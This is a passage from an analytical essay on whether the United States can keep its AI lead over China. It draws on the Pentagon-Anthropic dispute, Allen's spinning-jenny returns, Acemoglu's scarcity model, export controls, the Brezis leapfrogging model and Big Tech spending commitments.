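A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic directly tests how much one decision in Washington can bind an American AI company. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

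In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ("Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", November 2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

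The dispute shows a government that is both strong and divided. Huang contrasts the Ming emperor Wanli, whose officials resisted him on only one question, with Henry VIII of England, who needed the Pope's permission to end his marriage. Unlike an imperial official, an American company can appeal to courts that the executive does not control. But the appeals court sided with the government, and companies have a reason not to set conditions if doing so can lose them military business.

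The direct damage to American AI leadership has been small, since Anthropic still builds some of the best models in the world. The larger risk is that all frontier companies come to depend on the approval of one administration. Three private companies would then resemble departments of one organization, at least on questions the government cared about.

### A single national project

Some proposals would go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

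Merging laboratories would give them an advantage in compute. If three companies have equal amounts, and the compute used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, combining the three would allow a run of a given size about nine and a half months earlier (ln 3 / ln 4 years). That is longer than most estimates of the current American lead, although the gain would come only once and would shrink if the companies could not use their chips together efficiently.

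The drawback is that one set of managers would choose the research. How serious this is depends on how they ran the project. The Manhattan Project had one budget, but it pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would succeed. Huang cites it as evidence that invention needs both government support and diversity. Many of the project's scientists were refugees, and they debated ideas constantly. He also doubts that it would have succeeded if Hitler had not driven Jewish scientists out.

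A forecaster who expects a single American project should probably predict a larger lead for the first year or so and be less sure of it afterwards. Centralization would help for longer if progress comes nearly entirely from scaling up known methods. But if progress needs new ideas every few months, the project might drop a good one and have no domestic rival to pursue it.

### Can researchers and companies still leave?

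European inventors carried most of their knowledge in their heads. AI researchers still can, and they move easily between American companies, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. A frontier company is harder to move because it depends on data centres, power contracts and chips in particular places, and a government that opposed its departure could use export controls to stop it from taking its most valuable assets. An American laboratory in conflict with Washington would therefore find it much harder to move to Paris or Abu Dhabi than a persecuted philosopher once found it to move to Amsterdam.

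Huang argues that China became technologically strong after 1978 partly by relying on freedoms available only outside the mainland. Chinese scientists worked at universities abroad, and high-technology startups partly exited the mainland by using the law and finance of Hong Kong and other places. He expects China to do less well as these channels close, and thinks semiconductors are a particularly difficult industry to develop alone. Frey reports that Chinese universities have reduced their collaboration with American scientists.

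Moving an AI company out of China has become politically sensitive. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta that December. In January 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry announced a review of the sale. Such cases may lead founders to leave earlier, before their companies are important enough for the government to stop, or not to start them in China at all.

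### Two rivals are fewer than Europe had

The United States and China compete, so a mistake by one need not stop AI development in the other. But two governments offer much less protection against a general halt than the many states of early modern Europe did. In the opening example, five independent governments all block a technique 3% of the time, while two do so 25% of the time. No third country has models close to those of the United States and China, so an agreement between the two to stop training larger models would come closer to binding everyone than any decision by a single European king. AI progress is therefore easier to halt than the European comparison suggests, which people who think frontier AI could be catastrophic may welcome.

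The competing-states argument implies that a leading country that blunders would lose its lead sooner in a close race than in isolation. If China makes a better decision than the United States, for example, the United States loses ground because the two are competing. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a lead would last.

Rivalry can also produce the centralization that, according to the theory, leads to stagnation. Supporters of a national AI project usually justify it by the race with China, and Chinese leaders can cite American export controls as a reason to direct companies more closely. The Warring States period, which falls partly within the era Huang considers China's most inventive, is an extreme example. Its kingdoms competed for more than two centuries, until Qin conquered the others in 221 BC and founded China's first empire.

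## Do wages, energy prices and scarcity decide who leads?

Even when nobody opposes a new machine, it can fail to spread because it costs more than the labour it saves. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks such costs explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Wages in Britain were high compared with the prices of machines and coal, so British producers gained more than others from using them to replace workers.

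Britain's early lead in steam engines rested partly on cheap coal. The first engines burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Britain had many mines, so its engineers had many engines to improve. As they reduced the coal an engine needed, engines became profitable in countries where coal was expensive, and Britain's cheap coal became less of an advantage. A lead that rests on prices can therefore shrink because the leader improves its own technology.

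### Allen's calculation for the spinning jenny

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tested his theory on the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one woman spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, invented it in the 1760s. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories, even though French officials had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it.

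Allen calculated the return to a woman who bought a jenny to spin at home. It is the rate r that solves

J = Σ (wΔL − m)/(1 + r)ᵗ,

summed over the ten years that a jenny lasted. J is the price of the jenny, w a spinner's wage for a full day, ΔL the number of full days of labour saved each year, and m the yearly cost of maintenance, which Allen put at 10% of the price. He assumed that women spun on 250 days a year for 40% of a full day, and that the jenny tripled output per hour. A woman could then spin the same yarn in a third of the time and save 250 × 0.4 × ⅔, or about 67 full days a year.

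| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny with 24 spindles | 840 | 2,800 |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6¼ | 9 |
| Labour saved per year | 417 | 600 |
| Maintenance per year | 84 | 280 |
| Net gain per year | 333 | 320 |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments yielded about 15%, so the jenny was an excellent purchase in England and a poor one in France. Allen calculated a return of −5.2% for India, but he had to infer both the price of a jenny and the spinner's wage from other prices. When he repeated the calculation for nine combinations of hours and productivity, the return ranged from 12% to 59% in England and reached 15% in France in only one.

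Allen uses the same reasoning to explain why the jenny was a British invention. Hargreaves needed about three years and probably less than £500 to develop it. On Allen's figures, about 360 jennies would have saved English spinners that much in a year. French inventors were just as ingenious. They built an automatic loom and a steam tractor, but neither machine was profitable at French prices.

### Did the jenny really pay only in England?

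Wages explain only part of the difference between the two returns. The wages Allen used imply that an English penny was worth two French sous, so a French jenny cost the equivalent of 1,400 pence, two thirds more than an English one. A French spinner paying the English price would have earned a return of about 22%, well above the 15% benchmark, while an English spinner paying the French price would have earned about 15%. The jenny's higher price in France therefore explains about as much of the low French return as cheap labour does.

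Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to another assumption, that a woman with a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn and work far less. Most poor families would probably have preferred to earn more. If a French spinner had kept her old hours and sold three times as much yarn at the old price, her return on the jenny would have been over 50%. That estimate is too high, because yarn prices fall once many spinners have jennies. Allen also found in 2011 that revising his model changed his results little. Still, the calculation suggests that wages alone did not keep the French from using the machine.

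The longest dispute is about what English spinners earned. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) collects more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Most women spun less than half a pound of yarn a day, while Allen assumed that a full-time worker spun a pound. They earned barely enough to support themselves, and their pay rose little in the mid-eighteenth century.

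In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen replied that many of these women were pupils in spinning schools, recipients of charity or part-time workers. Recorded earnings for the 1750s range from 0.2 to 16 pence a day, which is hard to explain unless hours varied greatly. He estimated that a typical spinner earned 3.2 pence a day by working 40% of the time at a full-time rate of 8 pence, and found that this matched the new data after 1730. Humphries and Schneider disagreed in *Wages at the wheel*, where a larger set of records still showed spinners earning little, even compared with other working women.

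The hours spinners worked matter less to the jenny's profitability than either side implies. In Allen's formula, the wage and the fraction of the day worked appear only as a product, so a woman who earned 3.2 pence in a full day would save as much money with a jenny as one who earned it in 40% of a day. Allen's main calculation assumes daily earnings of only 2.5 pence. Low pay is therefore not evidence that the jenny was unprofitable.

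The timing is a stronger objection. If pay did not rise in the decades before Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, high wages cannot explain why it appeared in the 1760s. Allen dates the sharp increase in the profitability of spinning machines to the late seventeenth century, more than half a century before the jenny. High wages may have been necessary, but something else must have determined when the machine was invented.

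### Low wages and skilled mechanics

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared the English counties between the 1760s and 1830s and found that industry grew fastest in those that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics. The high-wage south lost much of its large textile industry to the north.

In the 2020 draft, which covers 41 counties, Kelly and colleagues explained 70% of the variation in textile employment with three variables: mechanical skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets. Other things equal, a county with wages 10% lower had nearly twice as large a share of its men in textiles by 1831. They measured skill by counting mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, most of whom had trained in the 1790s. Mechanics might have moved to counties that already had mills, so the researchers also predicted skill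 from the cost of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before the mills, and got the same result.

A county's distance from coal did not help predict its textile employment. Early textile machines used little steam power, so Kelly and colleagues think coal mattered instead by giving cheap heat to Britain's metal trades, which trained the people who later built the machines.

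This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Allen's theory, in which machines should have spread first in the south, where they saved the most expensive labour. Allen could answer that northern wages were low only by English standards. But Kelly and colleagues argue that unskilled French workers were no cheaper than English ones after adjusting for their lower productivity, and that highly skilled workers were considerably more expensive in France. A shortage of mechanics in France would also explain why a jenny cost two thirds more there. A village carpenter could build a jenny, but later machines needed precise metal parts, so skill probably mattered more as the technology advanced.

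### China's cheap labour

In the 1970s the historian Mark Elvin explained China's stagnation as a "high-level equilibrium trap", an argument that resembles Allen's. As the population grew, labour became cheap while land, fuel and metal became scarce. Chinese farming and water transport were already so good that small improvements could free few resources. Sensible merchants therefore tried to save materials, not labour, and had little reason to build machines. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) cites Elvin's best-known example, an advanced hemp-spinning wheel that Chinese producers used in the fourteenth century but later abandoned and never adapted to cotton.

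Elvin's trap fits the seventeenth century, when productivity rose after war and famine had made workers scarce, but not the early Ming dynasty. China had fewer people in 1400 than in the 1120s, so labour should have been more valuable, but on Broadberry and Zhai's figures productivity stagnated until the 1620s. The trap plausibly explains why Qing China did not mechanize when Britain did, but it does not explain well why China's technical progress had slowed long before then.

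### When war cut off trade

Historians cannot rerun the Industrial Revolution with different wages, but wars have sometimes changed prices suddenly for reasons unrelated to technology. In 1860 British mills got 77% of their cotton from the American South and 17% from India. The American Civil War (1861–1865) cut off most of the American supply, and British output of cotton goods fell by up to half. Indian cotton was dirtier, and its seeds were hard to remove without damaging the fibres.

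Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, counted British patents for the three kinds of machine that removed seeds and dirt from cotton. These patents made up 4–6% of patents for cotton preparation and spinning before the American Civil War, over 15% during it, and 6% again by 1867. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow went through four designs of seed-removing machine in four years. Mills wasted 19–30% less Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862.

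The shortage therefore encouraged invention, mostly of ways to use the substitute that was still available. Britain could respond quickly because it already had the world's leading textile-machine industry. A country without one might have made less cloth instead.

The opposite happened in French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars, when France, the follower, lost access to goods from Britain, the leader. Fighting disrupted British trade with northern Europe from 1803, and from 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British products out of the Continent. Smugglers still brought them in, but mostly through southern Europe, so northern France went from the easiest part of the country for British traders to reach to one of the hardest.

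In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) used this change to measure the effect of protection from British competition. Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Growth was fastest where British goods had become hardest to get, while several southern regions stagnated or shrank. Wool spinning and leather, in which France traded less with Britain, did not follow this pattern.

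The blockade also had lasting effects. For every extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of protection, it had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. French exports of cotton goods grew substantially after the war. If French wages had been too low for spinning machines ever to be profitable, a few years of protection should not have created an industry that survived for decades. Protection did not change the number of spindles per worker, which is evidence against the idea that machines became worthwhile because wages had risen.

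Even so, France did not overtake Britain in cotton. French manufacturers had relied heavily on mechanics recruited from Britain despite its ban on skilled workers emigrating. Protection helped France use British methods on a large scale, which is different from inventing better ones.

### When does scarcity encourage innovation?

Scarcity has two opposing effects on innovation. It makes an invention that saves the scarce input more valuable, but it also leaves less of that input to use with the invention. Acemoglu worked out which effect is larger.

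In his main model, a company chooses a level of technology θ to maximize G(L, Z, θ) − c(θ), where G depends on labour L and other inputs Z, and c is the cost of developing the technology. The company keeps improving the technology until the gain from a little more, ∂G/∂θ, equals the extra cost. If workers become scarcer, this gain rises only when

∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0.

A shortage of workers encourages innovation only if better technology reduces the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. Machines that take over workers' tasks often do this. In the Cobb-Douglas function, economists' most common formula for output, better technology always makes an extra worker more productive, so a shortage of workers discourages innovation. Acemoglu therefore thinks that scarcity may have encouraged innovation in eighteenth-century Britain without necessarily doing so today.

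Acemoglu does not discuss AI, but a simple example shows what his condition would mean for it. Suppose a model's capability is f(eC), where C is compute and e is algorithmic efficiency. A small improvement in efficiency then raises capability by C·f′(eC) per unit of e. With x = eC, this gain is larger for a company with less compute only if f′(x) + x·f″(x) < 0. The table shows what a company gains by doubling its efficiency from 1 to 2 on three possible curves.

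| Capability curve | Gain with 100 units of compute | Gain with 10 units | Effect of scarcity on efficiency work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, √x | 4.1 | 1.3 | Discourages |
| Logarithm, log₂ x | 1 | 1 | None |
| Saturating, 1 − 1/x | 0.005 | 0.05 | Encourages |

Every power law with a positive exponent discourages efficiency work in this way, and any curve that flattens faster than a logarithm encourages it.

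AI progress can fit any of the three curves, depending on how we measure it. Scores on school mathematics level off near 100%. Epoch AI's general index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year while compute grew exponentially, which looks like a logarithm. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every few months, which looks like a power law. These comparisons assume that effective compute is the main cause of progress. The relevant curve depends on what a company sells. A company that sells long, difficult work is probably closest to the power law, so more compute makes efficiency research more valuable to it.

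The condition also leaves the cost of efficiency research unchanged when compute is scarce. But AI researchers have to test most ideas by training models, so a company with few chips can test fewer ideas. Scarcity is therefore more likely to slow efficiency research, even on the logarithmic curve.

### Chinese companies with fewer chips

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. There is some evidence that the shortage of compute has pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running and a cheaper method of training models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its first well-known reasoning model, with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had used for o1, although the figure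 for o1 is speculative.

However, the largest advances came from companies with plenty of compute. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with more compute, and reasoning models. Most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1, and copying a method known to work takes fewer failed experiments than finding it. American companies can also adopt any efficient methods DeepSeek publishes.

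Distillation probably helps Chinese companies more than their own efficiency research does. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold without closing it. Like British inventors during the American Civil War, companies that are short of chips are making use of something still plentiful, in this case the answers of American models.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal efficiency would be about 11 months behind (ln 10/ln 12 years). Chinese companies have been about six months behind, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 times in effective compute. If they have a tenth of the leader's compute, they would be getting nearly three times as much out of each unit,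 through better methods, distillation or both. But the tenfold figure describes the total budgets of two smaller companies, so the gap in training compute, and with it the efficiency advantage, may be smaller.

Wages matter for AI too. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese companies have cheap researchers and scarce chips, so it makes sense for them to use more of their researchers' time to save compute, as Elvin's merchants used cheap labour to save materials. American companies have expensive researchers and plentiful chips, so they have a stronger reason to automate research. If Allen's theory holds for AI, replacing researchers with machines will become profitable first in the United States.

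### Huawei's chips and China's electricity

Export controls both help and hinder Chinese chipmaking. Limits on sales of American chips protect Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, from its strongest competitor, Nvidia, much as the blockade protected French spinners. Limits on chipmaking equipment hold Huawei back, as Britain tried to hold back French spinners by banning exports of textile machinery until 1843. Some machinery got out despite that ban, and a few good mechanics could build a spinning machine. But very few companies can make the equipment needed for the most advanced chips, so Huawei may need much longer than the nine years in which French spinning grew nearly fourfold.

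Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI counts weak domestic chip production and export controls among the handicaps of Chinese AI companies, but thinks China is more likely to catch up in chips over a longer period. DeepSeek has already adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, much as British mills adapted to Indian cotton. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so DeepSeek's adaptation is only weak evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia at the frontier.

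Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so China's abundant supply is probably less of an advantage than Britain's cheap coal was. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $4,900 of electricity in its lifetime, and halving that price would cut the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by only 7%.

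The amount of electricity available matters more than its price. A country that can connect data centers quickly can use less efficient chips, just as coal mines could use wasteful steam engines. American companies with better chips may have to wait for power. Quick connections would help China a lot if it had enough chips, but chips are currently its main shortage, so extra electricity does little to close the gap with the United States.

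### Do export controls lengthen the American lead?

One view is that export controls force Chinese companies to become more efficient and build their own chips, so the American lead will shrink. DeepSeek's methods and the history of French spinning support this. The opposite view is that compute and efficiency reinforce each other, so the companies with the most chips also make the most discoveries. The origins of the transformer and of reasoning models support this, as does the cost of experiments. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, also argues that efficiency multiplies compute but cannot replace it.

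For the next few years, the second view is more convincing. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much in two to three years, because American companies are building data centers so quickly and Chinese chip production is hard to expand. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. Export controls have probably lengthened the American lead, though nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips.

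Over ten years the first view becomes more plausible, because protection could give Huawei the customers and experience it needs. A forecaster who expects controls to preserve a lead should therefore say for how long, and watch whether the Chinese lag grows as American companies pull further ahead in compute. If the lag stays at about six months, Chinese companies must be compensating through efficiency, distillation or smuggled chips. If it grows to a year or more, scarcity is probably holding them back.

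## Why are leaders overtaken when the technology itself changes?

High wages can push producers towards machines, as Allen argued for Britain. They can also keep a country out of a new industry, because producers in a poorer country can buy the same machines and pay their workers less. In the 1993 model by Brezis and colleagues, long experience with one technology makes the leader's workers productive and expensive, so a poorer rival takes up the next technology first.

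The model has two countries, Britain and the United States, with equal numbers of workers who are equally good at producing food. In manufacturing, output per worker rises with the amount the country has already made using the same technology, an effect economists call learning by doing. Learning slows as the technology matures. The knowledge stays inside the country, because people pass on much of it face to face, but no company can keep it from its neighbours. Consumers in both countries spend a fixed share m, more than half, of their income on manufactures.

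Suppose Britain starts far ahead, so that it makes all the manufactures and the United States makes all the food. British workers receive a share m of world income and American workers the rest, which makes British wages m/(1 − m) times American wages. As long as the technology stays the same, Britain's productivity lead can only grow, because only the British are learning from making manufactures. The wage gap does not grow with it, because British productivity gains lower the price of manufactures, which benefits American buyers too.

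### When does the follower switch?

Now suppose someone invents a second technology, which would be better than the first in a country with equal experience of both. Britain has no experience of it, so productivity with the new method would start below what British factories already achieve, and no British company wants it. An American company, which pays lower wages, can use it to undercut the British if

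(starting productivity of the new method) / (current British productivity) > (1 − m)/m.

If m is 0.75, British wages are three times American wages and the threshold is one third. In the table, the American wage is 1 and the British wage is 3.

| | British productivity of 10 | British productivity of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting productivity of the new method | 4 | 4 |
| Ratio of new to old | 0.40 | 0.27 |
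| Labour cost per unit, Britain, old method | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Labour cost per unit, Britain, new method | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Labour cost per unit, United States, new method | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Result | Americans adopt it | Nobody adopts it |

In the first case, the wage gap falls immediately from 3 to 2.5, and an eighth of American workers move into manufacturing. They learn quickly because the method is new, while British learning has almost stopped. By the time American productivity reaches 10, half of American workers are in manufacturing. If Britain has not improved in the meantime, its real wages have fallen by 24%, because American competition has cut the price of British exports relative to food. The United States then becomes the leader, and Britain is the low-wage country when the next technology arrives.

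In the second case, Britain's larger lead protects it. The same invention would have ended British leadership if it had arrived earlier, when British productivity was 10. With British productivity at 15, nobody uses the invention, although it would have become the better method with experience. This protection can end, because British learning slows down and outsiders may improve the new method before anyone sells it. If they raised its starting productivity from 4 to a little over 5, American companies would enter.

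British companies might foresee all this and still not switch. A company that switched early would bear the cost of learning, while its neighbours would benefit for free. So each company prefers to wait until the new method is cheaper, and none goes first. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could solve the problem by paying companies to switch.

They also say that overtaking requires four conditions: a large wage gap, a new method that looks poor to experienced producers, old experience that is of little use in the new method, and much more room for the new method to improve. Japan, the successor they had in mind, no longer met the first condition well. If Japanese wages were 73% of American ones, as incomes per head were in 1979, a new technology would have had to start with at least 73% of the old one's productivity for low wages to make it profitable in Japan.

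### Did high wages keep the Dutch out of cotton?

Their main example is eighteenth-century Holland, which was rich from shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that wages were said to be higher in Holland than in England. English cotton also began as an inferior product. For most of the century, according to the Economic History Society's *Spinning little stories*, English "cotton" cloth was cotton woven across linen threads, because English spinners could not make cotton thread strong enough to stretch lengthwise on a loom. According to the textile historian Styles, weavers began using yarn from Richard Arkwright's spinning machines only in about 1773.

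Brezis and colleagues did not measure what cotton spinning would have cost the Dutch. The best evidence on Dutch wages and industry comes from a slightly later period. Mokyr (1972), in *The Industrial Revolution in the Low Countries*, compared the Netherlands with Belgium, where Lievin Bauwens introduced a spinning machine smuggled from England in 1798. By 1810, the Belgian city of Ghent had 115,000 mechanical spindles and about 10,000 workers running them. There was little similar development in the Netherlands. Belgium had 37,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1846, while the Netherlands had about 7,200 in 1853.

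An official survey of 1819, when one king ruled both countries, put the average industrial wage for adults at 74.8 cents a day in the Dutch provinces and 47.8 cents in the Belgian ones. Mokyr thinks this gap mattered because factory owners had to pay for new machines out of their own profits. In his model, the stock of machines grows at the rate

g = s·n·k·(c/b − 1),

where s is the share of profits that owners reinvest, n the number of workers per machine, k the number of machines that one machine-builder makes in a given time, c the value of what a factory worker produces and b the wage. A higher wage reduces profits and also makes machines more expensive to build. If a worker produced 100 cents' worth of cloth a day, an invented figure, the term in brackets would be 1.09 at the Belgian wage and 0.34 at the Dutch wage. Belgian industry would then grow more than three times as fast.

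The regional figures partly support him. Modern industry began in the 1830s in the two Dutch provinces with the lowest wages, Overijssel and North Brabant. But Hainaut, a centre of Belgian heavy industry, paid 77.1 cents, more than the Dutch average. Mokyr attributes this partly to its coal mines, where wages were traditionally higher.

Belgium had other advantages, including coal, iron and earlier access to the French market. Dutch businessmen also had a reputation for caution. Mokyr doubts that coal explains the whole difference, since Belgian cotton and wool mills used imported raw materials and steam power became common only after 1825. Government policy does not explain the gap well during the years of joint rule, because the Dutch king put much of his own money into Belgian industry.

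By 1798, the Dutch had already lost the technological lead to England, and both they and the Belgians were copying English machines. Mokyr's evidence therefore supports the 1993 model's claim that high wages discourage a new industry, but it does not show that high wages were why the Dutch lost the lead.

Britain later had the same trouble in cotton itself. *The Decline of the British Cotton Industry* reports that the industry still relied on the spinning mule and the Lancashire loom in the 1960s, long after almost every other country had discarded them. It attributes this to the industrial structure Britain had inherited from nineteenth-century competitive capitalism. That explanation does not depend on wages, so a leader may keep using an old technology even where the 1993 model does not apply.

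### Do AI companies keep what they learn?

In the model, nobody in the leading country invests early because everyone shares what is learned. The assumption of shared learning fits AI only partly. Frontier companies keep much of their training method secret, although employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A company that can keep what it learns to itself has a reason to work on a new method while the new method is still worse than the old one.

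AI companies are researching alternatives to their current designs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs. Google DeepMind is working on models that simulate the world. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sees about a 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big ideas.

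Investors are also funding start-ups that pursue alternatives to larger language models. AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised $1 billion or more, and Odyssey has raised $310 million, for a total of about $3.3 billion. That is less than half a percent of the $745 billion that the big technology companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). Including the large companies' own spending on alternatives would raise that share.

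Research on individual firms gives a reason to doubt that a leader can stay ahead just by keeping what it has learned. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studies hard drive makers between 1981 and 1998. The established companies could innovate more cheaply than newcomers and had good reason to move first, yet they innovated less. The paper estimates that at least 57% of the gap in innovation came from their reluctance to take sales away from their own older products. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical study in which each firm keeps its own learning, finds that a newcomer can delay or prevent an established firm's response by choosing when to enter.

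But a company can lose its lead without its country losing it. Before 2017 Google concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI then took the lead from Google with the transformer, but both companies are American. If World Labs, another American company, replaced OpenAI, the United States would still lead. A breakthrough by AMI Labs in Paris or Ineffable Intelligence in London could move the lead out of the United States, though none of these start-ups is Chinese.

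### What could take the place of low wages?

Low wages are a much smaller advantage in AI than in cotton, because most of the money goes on compute. Suppose salaries are a fifth of an American company's costs, a Chinese company pays its researchers 43% as much, roughly as DeepSeek does, and compute costs the same in both countries. The Chinese company would then pay 89% as much for the same work, so a new method would become profitable in China first only if it started with at least 89% of the old one's productivity, rather than one third. If export controls make chips more expensive in China, this small advantage may disappear.

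Differences in revenue could restore the larger gap. An American company that moves chips from serving customers to developing an unproven method loses the income those chips earned from its best model. If an hour of computing earns three times as much with that model as with a Chinese one, the Chinese company gives up only a third as much income by experimenting, and the threshold is again one third. This gives Chinese companies a motive to try a different method, but not the chips to test it at scale.

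### Does committed spending tie American companies to the old method?

American companies have committed large sums to the current way of building AI. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as of October 2026. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not begun, some of them for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley count from August that found similar amounts. Bloomberg's total overstates how much the companies have committed to AI, because it includes some purchases unrelated to data centers.

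Money already spent can have the same effect as experience in the 1993 model. Suppose, as before, that electricity is 14% of a chip's lifetime cost. A company that has already bought the chip has only the electricity left to pay for, so it should keep using the chip until a new system can do the same work for less than 14% of the old full cost. A rival that has not bought chips yet should choose the new system as soon as it costs less than the old one. If the new system costs half as much, the rival will choose it and the leader will keep running its old chips.

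This effect should be temporary for chips, which last about five years. A 30-year lease lasts longer, but it covers a building with power and cooling that can hold other machines. The leader can also buy the new system when it adds capacity, and if it is expanding quickly, it would soon have more of the new system than the old one.

The commitments are therefore a serious handicap only if the next technology needs far less computing, or a very different kind of machine. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who believes the age of scaling is over, expects a return to research "just with big computers". If he is right, the country with the most data centers would also have an advantage in the next generation. If he is wrong about the computers, Alphabet and Meta would have less left to invest in the replacement, because they are already spending more cash than they bring in.

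### What would count as a new generation?

A larger language model does not count as a change in the technology itself, because the leader's experience carries over to it. The reasoning models of 2024 did not count either, because OpenAI built them on its existing language models. The table gives rough judgments on four more radical possibilities.

| Possible change | Does it start out worse? | Does experience with language models help? | Would today's data centers still be useful? |
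|---|---|---|---|
| World models, which learn to predict events from video and other observations | Yes, at general work | Partly | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | Yes, outside games and similar tasks | Partly | Yes |
| Language models combined with explicit logical rules | Unclear | Mostly | Yes |
| Methods that learn from little data, using little power | Unknown | Probably not much | Many would not |

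The last of these would threaten American leadership most, but nobody has made it work at scale. Pure reinforcement learning is closer to what the leading companies already do, since they use reinforcement learning to improve language models after initial training.

World models fit the 1993 conditions best. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose versions to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Improving them requires recordings of people doing ordinary tasks, which are much harder to find than text, and start-ups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Low wages could matter here much as they did in cotton. A country with cheap labour and many factories could collect these recordings at lower cost, which would favour China, particularly in robotics.

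Rankings of the best models would show a change in the technology too late, because the new method would rank poorly at first. A better sign would be a method that improves faster than language models did with the same amount of data and compute, even if it is still far behind them. Another would be newcomers with no language-model experience matching the established companies at the new method. If old chips became much cheaper to rent while the use of AI kept growing, that would suggest that customers were moving to something that does not need them. AI systems that do research could help the leading companies find the new method first, which would remove much of the follower's opportunity.

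## How does knowledge leave a leader, or stop reaching it?

Even when the technology itself does not change, a leader can lose its advantage if leaks help other countries catch up, or if isolation from their ideas slows its own progress. The remedies conflict because a government or company that closes itself off to stop leaks also keeps out new ideas.

Some knowledge travels easily because people can write it down, but even a recipe, as Mokyr points out, assumes that the cook knows how much a cup is and when water is boiling. Much of this supporting skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and practising because nobody can put all of it into words. A French company founded in the 1680s made superior plate glass by pouring it onto a perfectly smooth metal table. British glassmakers understood the idea and tried for decades to copy it but never matched the French quality.

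### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep both kinds of knowledge at home. In 1719, after the financier John Law had recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain to work in France, Parliament made it a crime to lure skilled workers abroad. Acts passed between 1750 and 1785 banned exports of many tools and machines. According to Bensimon's *Artisans Abroad* (2023), artisans who emigrated lost their nationality and property, and recruiters faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

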